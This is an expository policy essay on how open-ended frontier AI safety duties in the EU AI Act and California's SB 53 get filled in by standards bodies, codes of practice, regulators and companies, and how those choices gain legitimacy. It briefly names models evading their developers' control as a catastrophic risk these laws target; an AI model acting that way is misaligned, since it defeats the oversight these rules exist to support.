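# Who fills the gaps in open-ended AI safety rules, and how those choices are made accountable

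## What frontier AI safety rules leave open, and who can fill the gaps

Frontier AI models are general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced systems in use. The European Union and some US states now have laws meant to reduce the gravest risks from these models, such as helping people build weapons or escaping their developers' control. Legislators wrote many of these laws' duties in broad terms. A duty to "assess and mitigate" serious risks, for instance, is an open-ended rule because it does not specify what a company must do to comply. Gap-filling means supplying what such a rule leaves out. A public authority can do this through formal rules or guidance. Experts can do it through a technical standard, which is a document of specifications that the members of a standards body agree on. A company can also do it by adopting a practice that nobody challenges.

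### The wording of two laws

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", which the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes as the most advanced or impactful models. *Article 55* of the Act requires providers to evaluate these models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including through adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Providers must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", report serious incidents "without undue delay", and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

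The article does not name a protocol, or a body to decide which tools reflect the state of the art. It does not specify how far mitigation must reduce a risk, or whether security must hold against a lone criminal or a foreign intelligence service. The definition of systemic risk elsewhere in the Act depends on words like "significant" and "reasonably foreseeable". A provider may show compliance through a code of practice until a harmonised standard (a European technical standard written at the Commission's request) is available. A provider that uses neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess, so this option also depends on how "adequate" is interpreted.

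California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, its main duty falls on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, a document explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten matters, including outside assessment, the security of unreleased models, the risks of using its own models internally, and "defining and assessing thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to judge whether a model could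 pose a catastrophic risk. The developer therefore sets its own thresholds. It may also change its framework, provided that it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

SB 53 defines a catastrophe precisely. A model must materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. But the statute sets no numerical probability, requiring only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". A developer that tolerated a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of such an incident and one that tolerated a one-in-a-million chance could each write a framework that fits the threshold clause.

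Both laws leave open two questions that come up wherever someone tries to fill the gaps. One is how a dangerous-capability test must be run. Such a test measures whether a model can, for example, guide a novice through making a pathogen. The result depends heavily on the tester's effort, and a half-hearted attempt can make a capable model look harmless. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, a chapter on regulating frontier AI, therefore stress elicitation, which means drawing out a model's latent abilities by giving it tools, better prompts, supporting software or further training.

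The other question is how much risk is acceptable. Better measurement cannot answer it, because the answer depends on how much danger to other people a model's benefits can justify. Both questions arise when someone sets the pass mark for a test, which is how well a model may perform at a dangerous task before its developer must add safeguards or hold it back. That decision needs both a sound measurement and a judgment about how much risk to accept.

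### Why legislators leave content open

Uncertainty is the most defensible reason for leaving safety rules open-ended. In 2024, Schuett and colleagues judged that the risks of frontier models were poorly understood, that testing them was "more art than science", and that experts disagreed widely about which safeguards suit which capabilities. Given this uncertainty, a legislature that wrote a test protocol into statute could have locked in a bad one.

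Statutes are usually the slowest kind of rule to amend, which makes this problem worse. California's legislators recognized this difficulty even for the simplest number in SB 53, the computing threshold that determines which models the law covers. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's key definitions every year and can recommend changes, but only the Legislature can enact them.

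Most of the relevant expertise is inside the companies. Their staff know which elicitation techniques work on their own models, and the best technique can differ sharply from one model to the next. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (2026) identifies another shortage. People trained in computer science think about how systems fail, while people trained in law think about who is responsible and what process a person is owed, and few know both fields well. The article gives the example of the AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be accurate and open to effective human oversight but does not settle what a provider should do if humans cannot effectively oversee the most accurate system.

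The same article disputes the complaint that technology changes faster than law. Title VII, the US statute against employment discrimination, does not define a fair hiring test. Federal agencies defined one in their 1978 guidelines, which they wrote for paper-and-pencil aptitude tests, but neither Congress nor the agencies have done the equivalent for machine-learning tools. The article therefore blames institutions for not updating their specifications. That is fair, but the guidelines needed updating because hiring tools had changed, so the speed of technological change is still part of the explanation.

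Political compromise also leaves gaps, as it did in California's SB 53. While the bill was before the Assembly, a committee added a requirement that developers include capability thresholds in their safety protocols and disclose when a model exceeds them. The state's Chamber of Commerce and technology trade groups opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. According to a later Assembly committee analysis, legislators removed the requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers "to address opposition concerns". Scientific uncertainty does not explain those deletions. Auditors can check whether a company follows its own protocol even while experts disagree about the ideal one.

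Vague rules can also provoke political opposition. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act defined its main terms generally and left the substance to regulations that a government department would write later. According to Just Security, critics objected that they could not evaluate a law whose operative rules had not been written. The bill died in 2025.

### Deciding in advance or afterwards

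*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), the standard economic account of this choice, compares deciding what a law requires before people act with deciding it afterwards. (By "standards", Kaplow means open-ended rules, not technical standards.) A precise rule takes more work to create because someone must decide beforehand what it should require. An open-ended rule takes more work to use because every company has to predict what it demands and every judge has to work out how it applies to past conduct. Precision also makes it easier for people to learn what the law requires, which makes them more likely to comply.

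A precise rule is worth its extra cost when *n* × *s* is greater than *F*, where *F* is the extra cost of writing it, *s* is the saving each time somebody applies it, and *n* is the number of times it will apply before it goes out of date. A speed limit governs millions of journeys, so the cost of choosing the number hardly matters. A test protocol for frontier models governs a handful of companies and may not stay current for long, so *n* is small and, on cost alone, there is a decent case for waiting.

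Cost alone is a poor guide when the harm is as large as the one SB 53 defines. A later judgment prevents harm only if the company anticipates that judgment, and a fine imposed after fifty deaths cannot undo them. Waiting lets a regulator learn from what companies do first, but companies that expect this may do less about safety to keep the eventual requirement low.

Kaplow also distinguished when a rule's content is set from how detailed it is. A speed limit is simple and set in advance, while a court can build a detailed doctrine case by case, after the events. The distinction matters for AI because much of the gap-filling happens after the legislature has acted but before the company does. A regulator or standards body that writes a protocol during that period tells companies what is required before they act, without the legislature having to know it in advance.

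Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with broad requirements and making them more specific as knowledge improves. They treat specificity as a matter of degree, to be decided separately for each requirement. It should depend on how well people understand the risk, whether anyone knows what conduct would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and how closely companies' incentives match the public's. Who should write the detail depends on expertise, how often it will need revision, the writer's own incentives, and whether a higher authority can oversee the writer.

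These tests gave uneven results when applied to nine safety practices from a UK government paper. Reporting duties could already be quite specific, because governments know roughly what information they want and companies have commercial reasons to withhold it. Security rules could be moderately specific, because national security experts can offer relevant knowledge. Rules on testing methods and capability thresholds should stay abstract for now, even in technical standards. Instead of detailed rules, the chapter recommends that regulators and third parties oversee companies closely and that regulators' expertise be built up urgently.

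The chapter states seven assumptions behind its advice. It assumes that risks are poorly understood and changing, and that many safety practices are new. Developers are assumed to be best placed to improve those practices, though their incentives diverge from the public interest. Regulators are assumed to lack expertise and information, but to be better at assessing a company's practices than at prescribing them. The last assumption is that developers can bear the legal uncertainty. If any of these is wrong, the case for more detailed rules is stronger.

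The assumption about assessment is the most doubtful of the seven. It is plausible for testing, where an expert can recognize a weak experiment without having designed a better one. It is much less plausible for acceptable risk, because an official can't judge a company's safety argument good enough without some idea of how much risk is acceptable. Unless another body has set that limit, the official sets it when making the judgment.

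Rules do not always become more specific over time. US nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements and shifted towards broader principles from the 1990s, after the detailed ones had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident and had come to seem too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues point out that those regulators at first knew more than the industry did, whereas AI regulators do not. They also recommend combining a broad duty with outside scrutiny. California adopted the broad duty but dropped the audits that would have provided part of that scrutiny.

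### Who can fill the gaps

Seven kinds of actor can fill the gaps in frontier AI safety rules. A legislature can amend its statute to add the detail. A regulator, meaning a public authority with legal power to write, interpret or enforce rules, can issue guidance or binding requirements. A standards body can convene experts to agree on a technical standard by consensus and vote. Code drafters, usually experts appointed by a public authority, can write a voluntary code that companies follow to show compliance. A company can fill the gaps itself and publish its choices in its safety framework. A private verifier can decide what proof of safety to accept when it checks a developer. A court can decide, usually after something has gone wrong, whether a company did enough.

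Brundage argues in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* that frontier AI needs a detailed, agreed account of what counts as "safe and secure enough", and that insurers, investors and corporate customers could add pressure by demanding that companies follow it.

If none of the other bodies acts, the company fills the gap by default, because it has to make some choice when it releases a model. A Just Security article predicts that the company's internal documentation will then become the working meaning of the law, and that courts and regulators will refer to it in the first disputes. The article cites no AI ruling in which this has happened, but it gives an example of what can follow when no outside body sets a benchmark. The Dutch tax administration used a risk-scoring algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefit claims and wrongly accused about 26,000 families. A published limit on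 errors might have forced an earlier correction, but none existed.

### Legitimacy and accountability

Most of these bodies are unelected and some are private, so people who live with their choices may ask why they should accept them. Good answers to that question give a body legitimacy, and political scientists who study the EU sort them into three kinds. Input legitimacy comes from participation and representation. The AI Act has some because voters elect the European Parliament, which helped to pass it. Output legitimacy comes from results, so a test protocol that reliably catches dangerous models has it no matter who wrote it. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, traces these two kinds to Fritz Scharpf and adds throughput legitimacy, which concerns the quality of the process between input and output. A drafting committee gains it by publishing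 its drafts, hearing groups other than industry and explaining why it rejected their proposals.

Participation, results and process do not substitute freely for one another. *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (Schmidt and Wood, 2019) reviews literature in which good results can make up for thin participation, and strong participation for poor results, but a good process makes up for neither. A bad process can still discredit both. The qualities of a good process may also conflict, as when opening up a consultation brings in so many business groups that it becomes less balanced. This affects the two open questions differently. A test protocol can earn acceptance largely by working. A limit on acceptable risk cannot be judged by its results in the same way, at least until a disaster, so its acceptance depends more on who had a say.

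Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For example, Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner, had to answer allegations of nepotism and corruption before a Belgian criminal court and the European Court of Justice. The forum need not impose the consequences itself, so an ombudsman who can only criticise still counts as a forum if a parliament may act on the criticism.

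Publishing a document is not accountability under this definition, because no particular forum has to examine it. Consultation does not qualify either, because it gathers views before a decision, whereas accountability concerns what the actor has already done. Under SB 53, a developer that breaches its own framework violates the statute and risks civil penalties. But a developer that sets a lax threshold, publishes it and keeps to it has met the framework duty, and no authority can reject the threshold as too lax under that duty. Under Article 55, a provider that follows neither a code nor a harmonised standard must at least submit its alternative to the Commission, which can find it inadequate.

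## How European standards bodies write requirements for the AI Act

Since 1985, under a policy called the New Approach, the EU has left the technical detail of many product safety laws to private standards bodies. Legislators write "essential requirements" into a law, and standards bodies turn them into specifications called harmonised standards. Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's law on standardisation, recognizes three bodies for this work: the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN), the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardisation (CENELEC) and the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). The AI Act follows the same model, although the Act is meant to protect fundamental rights, such as freedom from discrimination, as well as health and safety.

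Companies do not have to follow a harmonised standard. But once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows it has a presumption of conformity. The European Commission explains that public authorities must then prove that the product breaks the law. Under Article 40 of the Act, as given in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, the presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers.

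### What the Commission has asked for

All the harmonised standards being prepared for the Act concern high-risk AI systems, not frontier models. A high-risk system is one that could significantly harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, such as software for hiring, law enforcement or running critical infrastructure. The Commission has asked for standards in ten areas: risk management, data quality, logging, transparency to users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management, and conformity assessment (checking that a system meets the rules).

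Article 40 also extends the presumption to general-purpose models, so frontier models could in principle qualify by following harmonised standards. But the Commission had not requested any technical standards for them, according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), and nobody can formally begin a harmonised standard without such a request. For now the Commission refers providers of these models to the code of practice, which does not carry the presumption.

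The work on high-risk standards still affects frontier developers, because a company that builds a hiring tool on a frontier model must meet the high-risk rules for that tool. It is also the best evidence so far of how European standards bodies handle open-ended AI rules, and it may indicate how a request for frontier-model standards would turn out.

### From request to draft

The procedure begins when the Commission sends a standardisation request, which lists the legal requirements to cover and sets a deadline. The Commission drafts it with the standards bodies, the member states' experts and EU-funded groups that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental interests. In *European standardization in flux* (2026), Hennessy and Mügge's study of how the EU tries to control standards bodies, two policymakers say the parties negotiate both the process and the substance before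 the Commission issues the request. The standards bodies can then accept or refuse it. If they accept, the Commission formally loses the power to interfere in their internal decisions or in what they write.

The Commission sent its request for AI standards to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act, and replaced it in June 2025 with a version that matched the final law. CEN and CENELEC must report on their progress every six months and explain in these reports how they have helped small companies and civil society groups take part.

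JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Danish Standards runs its secretariat. Experts join through their national standards bodies, and more than 1,000 now take part, making it the largest technical committee in CEN and CENELEC. In November 2025, Hennessy and Mügge counted 40 documents that the committee had published or was developing, including 31 intended as harmonised standards.

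### EN 18286 from enquiry to citation

EN 18286, on quality management systems, was the first of these documents to complete the procedure. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and records an organisation uses to make sure its work meets requirements.

One of JTC 21's working groups wrote the draft, and CEN opened the public enquiry on 30 October 2025. In an enquiry, the national standards bodies judge the draft, and anyone with an interest can comment. CEN and CENELEC have members in 34 countries, including seven outside the EU, such as the United Kingdom and Türkiye. Under a 2022 law, only the national standards bodies can make decisions on standards the Commission has requested, so companies can supply experts and comments but cannot vote.

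A second ballot, the Formal Vote, normally follows the enquiry. But in October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip it for a group of AI standards if the enquiry went well. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the committee would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of each standard. A trade union or a national body could therefore point out a fault during the enquiry, and the uncorrected text could still gain legal effect.

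It is unclear whether members voted a second time on EN 18286. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry for the standard, gives 11 June 2026 as the date on which formal approval closed but doesn't specify whether this involved a second vote. The wording did change after the enquiry opened, which suggests that the drafters acted on at least some comments. The scope in the draft, CEN's *prEN 18286*, covered any organisation that provides AI systems, while the later version adds that the document is primarily for providers of high-risk systems.

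CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard had no special legal status until the Commission had assessed whether it matched the Act and then cited it in the Official Journal. The Commission cited it through an implementing decision, and the presumption of conformity took effect on 14 October 2026, three months after adoption and almost three and a half years after the original request.

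A member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection if it thinks that a harmonised standard does not entirely satisfy the requirements it is supposed to cover. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the standard's citation. In Bovens's terms, this makes the Commission a forum that can impose consequences, but an awkward one, because the objector is asking it to admit that its own assessment was wrong. A company, a charity or a person harmed by a system cannot use this procedure directly and must persuade a government or the Parliament to object.

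### What the first standard settles

In ISO 9001, the best-known international standard on quality management, quality includes meeting customers' expectations. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 instead limits quality to compliance with the AI Act, including the Act's protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. Under this definition, a provider of a discriminatory hiring tool would fail even if its customers were satisfied.

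The draft then requires the provider to identify which legal requirements apply, write a strategy for meeting them, assign responsibilities and ensure that its staff are competent. The provider must also manage risks and data, test the system during development, control suppliers and later changes to the system, monitor it in use, and report serious incidents. An annex describes how to consult people about a system's effects on their fundamental rights. CEN labels this annex "informative", which in standards means that a provider can ignore it and still conform.

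These requirements cover how an organisation runs itself. Checking a provider against them can reveal that it never tested its system or left nobody in charge of incidents. They do not specify how accurate a hiring tool must be or how much risk of unfair rejection is tolerable. Separate standards on accuracy, robustness and risk management are supposed to cover these questions, and the risk management document was still a working draft when CEN circulated the EN 18286 draft. The first gap that European standards bodies have filled is one of the easier ones, because organisations have decades of experience with quality management and a standard on it can be precise without deciding how much harm is acceptable.

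### How the Commission checks the drafts

The Commission's formal power is greatest at the beginning and end of the procedure, but it has also stayed close to the drafting. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports how the Commission described its role in a February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman's inquiry. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that handles regulation and compliance. They attend meetings, explain what the law means and point out problems early, but they have no vote and do not draft. The Ombudsman has since asked the Commission for more openness about the process.

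In February 2025 about a dozen officials from several Commission departments and its in-house research centre reviewed every draft harmonised standard for the Act. They found three main kinds of fault: technical requirements at the wrong level of detail, documents that did not fit together properly, and problems with structure and scope. The Commission did not identify in its account which drafts had which faults, so it is hard to tell how serious they were. But the review took place two months before the deadline for finished standards, and editing in the last few weeks cannot fix faults of scope and structure.

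The officials used a checklist that the Commission had agreed with CEN and CENELEC, and they will use it again for the final assessments. Under the checklist, a harmonised standard should be consistent with EU law, should not interpret legal requirements, and should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. Its tests should be reproducible, so that compliance can be verified objectively. Its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources.

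Parts of this list fit the AI Act badly. EN 18286 has whole clauses on competence and resources because Article 17 of the Act requires a management system rather than a product feature. The Commission cited the standard anyway, so the assessors cannot have applied the list literally on this point.

Drafters cannot both avoid interpreting the law and leave no room for arbitrary choices unless the law supplies a number or a method. The Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so drafters must either specify the level, which means interpreting the law, or leave the choice to the provider.

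Hennessy and Mügge raise the same difficulty about bias, the subject of at least two JTC 21 projects. Someone has to decide how much bias may remain in a system after its developers have tried to remove it, which Hennessy and Mügge regard as an ethical question beyond the technical expertise of standards bodies. For high-risk systems, this question is the counterpart of how much catastrophic risk a frontier model may pose, and the Commission's checklist does not help to answer it. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it assesses whether a standard guarantees the level of protection the law requires, but also that it has no power to interfere with technical content if the legal objectives are met. Where the technical content determines the level of protection, officials cannot assess that protection without also judging the content.

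### Why an existing international standard would not do

The EU normally prefers to adopt international standards, and world trade rules encourage it to. CEN and CENELEC can adopt a finished international standard, with or without changes, under agreements with their international counterparts, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems published in 2023, was an obvious candidate for quality management.

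The Commission assessed ISO/IEC 42001 against Article 17 of the AI Act and ruled it unsuitable. It found basic differences in what the two texts meant by "risk" and in what their management systems were for. Hennessy and Mügge, who interviewed two members of JTC 21 about the episode, explain that ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk as operational risk, while the AI Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If a bank's credit-scoring system wrongly turned down a small group of applicants, an assessment of the bank's operations might rate this as minor because the bank would lose little business, but it is the kind of harm that the Act addresses.

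The same interviewees also said that the international standard deals with an organisation and its processes, whereas the Act regulates products. EN 18286 therefore had to tie the management system to the legal requirements for each AI system. JTC 21 still used the earlier work, and an annex to its draft shows which clauses correspond to those of ISO/IEC 42001.

The decision is a good test of whether the Commission's checks have any force. Accepting the international standard would have been quicker, and companies already using it would have welcomed the saving, but the Commission and the European drafters rejected it because its purpose differed from the law's. The same problem is likely to arise with frontier models if the Commission ever considers adopting an industry document, since a company's own risk framework may define risk partly as harm to the company.

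### Missed deadlines and the 2026 postponement

The 2023 request gave CEN and CENELEC until April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. CEN did not open the enquiry on EN 18286, the most advanced of the documents, until October.

The dates suggest that the first deadline was never realistic. The EU published the final text of the Act in July 2024, fourteen months after the Commission sent its request, and the drafters then had nine months to finish ten areas of work. The second deadline came about two months after the amended request. Product standards usually deal with matters such as electrical safety, but this request added fundamental rights, a subject new to the drafters. JTC 21 had to find expertise on it and reach consensus among a very large membership. It also had more drafting to do because there was no usable international standard for quality management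 and because of the faults that officials found in February 2025.

In October 2025 the governing boards of CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the work. They allowed committees to skip the Formal Vote and asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. The full working groups would then receive the drafts "for information and final comments" before the public enquiry. CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary, and aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. In October 2026, EN 18286 was still the only standard the Commission had cited, and the rest were in development.

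By then legislators had changed the law to allow for the delay. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July 2026, nine days before most of the Act's rules were to take effect. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems in listed areas of use, such as hiring and law enforcement, to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, the duties now start on 2 August 2028. European Parliament Research notes that the regulation lists the late standards among the reasons for the postponement.

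Harmonised standards are voluntary, so legislators could have let the duties begin without them. Each provider would then have had to work out what the Act required and defend its answer to an authority. That would have been expensive, especially for small companies, and authorities in different countries might have reached different conclusions. But the delay leaves people without the Act's protection when their job applications or benefit claims go through these systems.

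The EU applied its rules for general-purpose models without waiting for standards. Providers' duties began in August 2025, when no harmonised standard existed or had been requested, and the Commission began enforcing them a year later. Providers could follow the voluntary code instead. For high-risk systems, the EU had relied on the standards bodies alone, and their lateness became a reason to delay that part of the law.

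### When the Commission can write the requirements itself

If harmonised standards are missing or inadequate, Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write its own technical requirements, called common specifications. Providers that follow them also get a presumption of conformity. The legislators seem to have intended this fallback for situations such as two missed deadlines.

In its February 2026 reply, however, the Commission said that it was not planning any common specifications. Its main reason was that standardisation produces specifications reflecting the state of the art and a consensus between industry and society, and it preferred to keep supporting JTC 21. It was considering other ways to help providers and could issue guidance to fill the gaps, provided that the help arrived before the duties began. It would reconsider common specifications if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards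 that failed its assessment.

The Commission could have defended this restraint on practical grounds, but did not. It needed about a dozen officials to review the drafts, a much smaller task than writing them. Schuett and colleagues similarly assume that AI regulators in general are better at assessing practices than at prescribing them. If the Commission had started its own drafts in 2025, it would probably have drawn on many of the same experts and might not have finished any sooner.

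The Commission's restraint also weakened its position. Political scientists use the phrase "shadow of hierarchy" for the pressure that private rule-makers feel when a government could take over their work. That pressure depends on the threat being believable. CEN and CENELEC had missed both deadlines, and the Commission said publicly that it had no present plan to replace the two bodies.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on standardisation, covering deadlines, common specifications and the use of specifications from outside the recognized European bodies. The work on AI standards gives reasons to look at all three. CEN and CENELEC missed two deadlines and kept the job, and the Commission did not use its fallback, common specifications. Outside specifications could save years of drafting, but the ISO/IEC 42001 decision shows that a finished document may have been written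 for another purpose, so someone would still have to compare it with the law clause by clause.

### How much control the Commission has

According to Hennessy and Mügge, the EU faces a dilemma because it needs the expertise of private standards bodies, but the details those bodies settle are too political to leave entirely to them. Their study compares how the EU deals with CEN and CENELEC, with ETSI, and with ISO and IEC. It draws on more than fifty official documents and on ten interviews with policymakers, standard-setters and civil society representatives, held between October 2024 and March 2025.

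They place the EU's methods on a scale from hard to soft control. Delegation is at the hard end, where the EU grants a body its authority by law and could take it away. Political scientists call the soft end orchestration, where the EU enlists a body that already has its own authority and can only encourage it. CEN, CENELEC and ETSI are nearer the hard end, because Regulation 1025/2012 gives them the exclusive right to write harmonised standards. ISO and IEC are nearer the soft end, because they would lose some prestige if the EU stopped recognising them but could continue their work. Real relationships fall between the two ends, since even the European bodies are independent organisations that have long histories and mostly fund themselves.

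The study finds eleven tactics along this scale, in six broad groups. The treatment of ETSI illustrates the harder tactics. In 2022 the Commission complained publicly that some multinational companies had acquired more votes in European standards bodies, especially ETSI, than the organisations that represent everyone else. It threatened to revise the 2012 regulation if the bodies did not reform. The EU then passed the law that reserves decisions on requested standards to national standards bodies, and ETSI changed its rules to comply. The Commission also gave ETSI only a secondary role in the AI request. ETSI's income from the Commission and a group of associated countries fell from just over €3 million in 2021 to just under €1.5 million in 2023. Nobody has publicly explained the fall, and it may not have been a punishment, but the study treats such funding as a significant means of influence.

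The Commission also has softer methods, such as setting the terms of debate. An EU expert group promoted "trustworthy AI" in 2019, and the phrase later appeared in documents from ISO and IEC and in JTC 21's programme. A Commission policymaker told the researchers that knowledge of the substance, not political pressure, wins arguments in standard-setting. This kind of influence depends on the issue and on the reputation of the official involved, so the Commission cannot rely on it.

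The Commission has moved towards tighter control of the AI standards work, and has said it is involved "much more than usual". The Commission normally hires independent consultants to assess harmonised standards, but for the AI Act it decided to use its own staff. Two JTC 21 members told Hennessy and Mügge that Commission officials had intervened when working-group drafts departed from the Act. The researchers treat this claim with caution because they could not confirm it and the officials have no vote.

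They consider the October 2025 measures the most striking case. If the Commission pushed CEN and CENELEC into them, they argue, it went well beyond its proper role and came close to taking over the bodies' authority. CEN and CENELEC said that they had acted "in consultation with institutional partners". The Commission later told the Ombudsman that it had "urged" the two bodies to deal with the problems in JTC 21. There was therefore pressure for faster work, but it is still unknown whether the Commission asked for a small drafting group and for a vote to be skipped.

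The study warns that such tactics may bring standards closer to the AI Act but weaken the European system's integrity and legitimacy. National bodies in Europe and the United States objected to the October 2025 measures, and press reports described a loss of trust between the European committee and its international counterpart. The EU depends on experts sent by participants, who have less reason to send them if they believe the Commission will override their consensus.

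This warning is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The researchers chose their interviewees largely by convenience and spoke to them off the record, so others cannot check what they said. The interviews ended seven months before the October 2025 measures, and the study's account of those measures relies mainly on the official announcement and press coverage. The study does not measure whether trust in European standards has fallen, and the researchers say it is too early to tell what the effects will be.

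The word "interference" also covers actions that affect legitimacy in different ways. When officials rejected ISO/IEC 42001, they held private drafters to the purposes of a law that an elected parliament had passed. That arguably made the result more legitimate, and it did not stop anyone from taking part. Handing six drafts to a small group and dropping a vote reduced participation, which weakened what Schmidt calls throughput legitimacy, the quality of the process. The aim was to produce output faster, but a year later most of it had still not arrived.

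## How the EU code of practice and official guidance fill gaps for general-purpose models

There are no harmonised standards for general-purpose AI models, so most of the detail on providers' duties comes from the voluntary code of practice. Independent experts wrote it for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Two of the code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, concern all providers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter, by far the longest, concerns only the few companies whose models fall under Article 55 because of their systemic risk.

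### How Article 56 works

*Article 56* of the EU AI Act, which legislators amended in July 2026, requires the AI Office to "encourage and facilitate" codes of practice. The Office may invite national authorities and providers of general-purpose models to take part in drafting them. Civil society groups, academics, independent experts and companies that build products on other firms' models "may support the process". The companies that will follow a code therefore have a more direct role than most other participants, but the article does not specify who writes the text or who settles disagreements.

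Article 56 requires the AI Office and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, on which the member states sit, to aim for a code that identifies the systemic risks and sets out how to assess and manage them in proportion to their severity and probability. The code should also take account of the interests of the people AI affects. Article 56 does not require the code to state how much risk is acceptable.

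The Commission then assesses whether the code covers the duties in the Act, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and publishes the result. Under the Act's original text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the AI Office and the Board made this assessment together. The Commission could also give a code "general validity" throughout the EU by approving it through an implementing act, a binding measure on which a committee of member states votes. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) removed that power. According to its recitals, codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity, so formal approval is not strictly necessary. Member states now only advise on the assessment.

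The Commission and the Board found the current code adequate on 1 August 2025. Since then, providers have been able to rely on it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, until a harmonised standard replaces it for that purpose. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) says that signatories also get a presumption of conformity, but the 2026 recital and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) both contradict this. The code's objectives, in a copy from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, include a warning that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

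A signatory that does everything in the code may still have to persuade the AI Office that it has met the law, but signing makes supervision easier. Muller and Teilhard De Chardin, in *GPAI Code of Practice*, expect potentially fewer audits and easier information requests. The Act also requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under a code into account when setting a fine.

Under Article 56, the Commission may write common rules itself, again through an implementing act and a committee vote, if the code was not ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office finds it inadequate. The code appeared three weeks before that date, so only a finding of inadequacy could now allow this, and the Commission would have to reverse its own published assessment to make one. As with common specifications for high-risk systems, the Commission is unlikely to use this fallback soon.

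### Ten months of drafting

Work on the code began in September 2024, when the AI Office appointed chairs and vice-chairs for four working groups. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, those responsible for the chapter describe themselves as "independent AI experts with experience in industry, academia, and policymaking". They included Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for work on deep learning, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the chapter by Schuett and colleagues on when AI rules should become more specific, was a vice-chair.

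The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final code on 10 July 2025, according to Freshfields' *The Final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The legal deadline was 2 May, and Deloitte's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) attributes the delay to substantive disagreements between participants. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports nearly 1,000 participants, including academics, developers, civil society groups and member states' representatives, while Deloitte reports more than 1,400 and describes them as industry stakeholders.

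In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs invited comments through an online survey, working group meetings and separate workshops for model providers. The workshops had a practical reason, since only a company that trains frontier models can explain whether a proposed test would fit into its development schedule, and it may not want to do so in front of competitors or critics. But critics outside the workshops could not challenge what providers told the chairs there. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that the workshops gave large technology companies privileged access, while everyone else had little chance to speak in the much bigger general meetings.

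Participants also disagreed about whether the safety chapter should concentrate on extreme risks to society, such as loss of control over AI, or give equal attention to harms that are already happening, such as violations of fundamental rights. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* describes considerable tension over this choice and notes that the broader version would have made providers' costs harder to predict.

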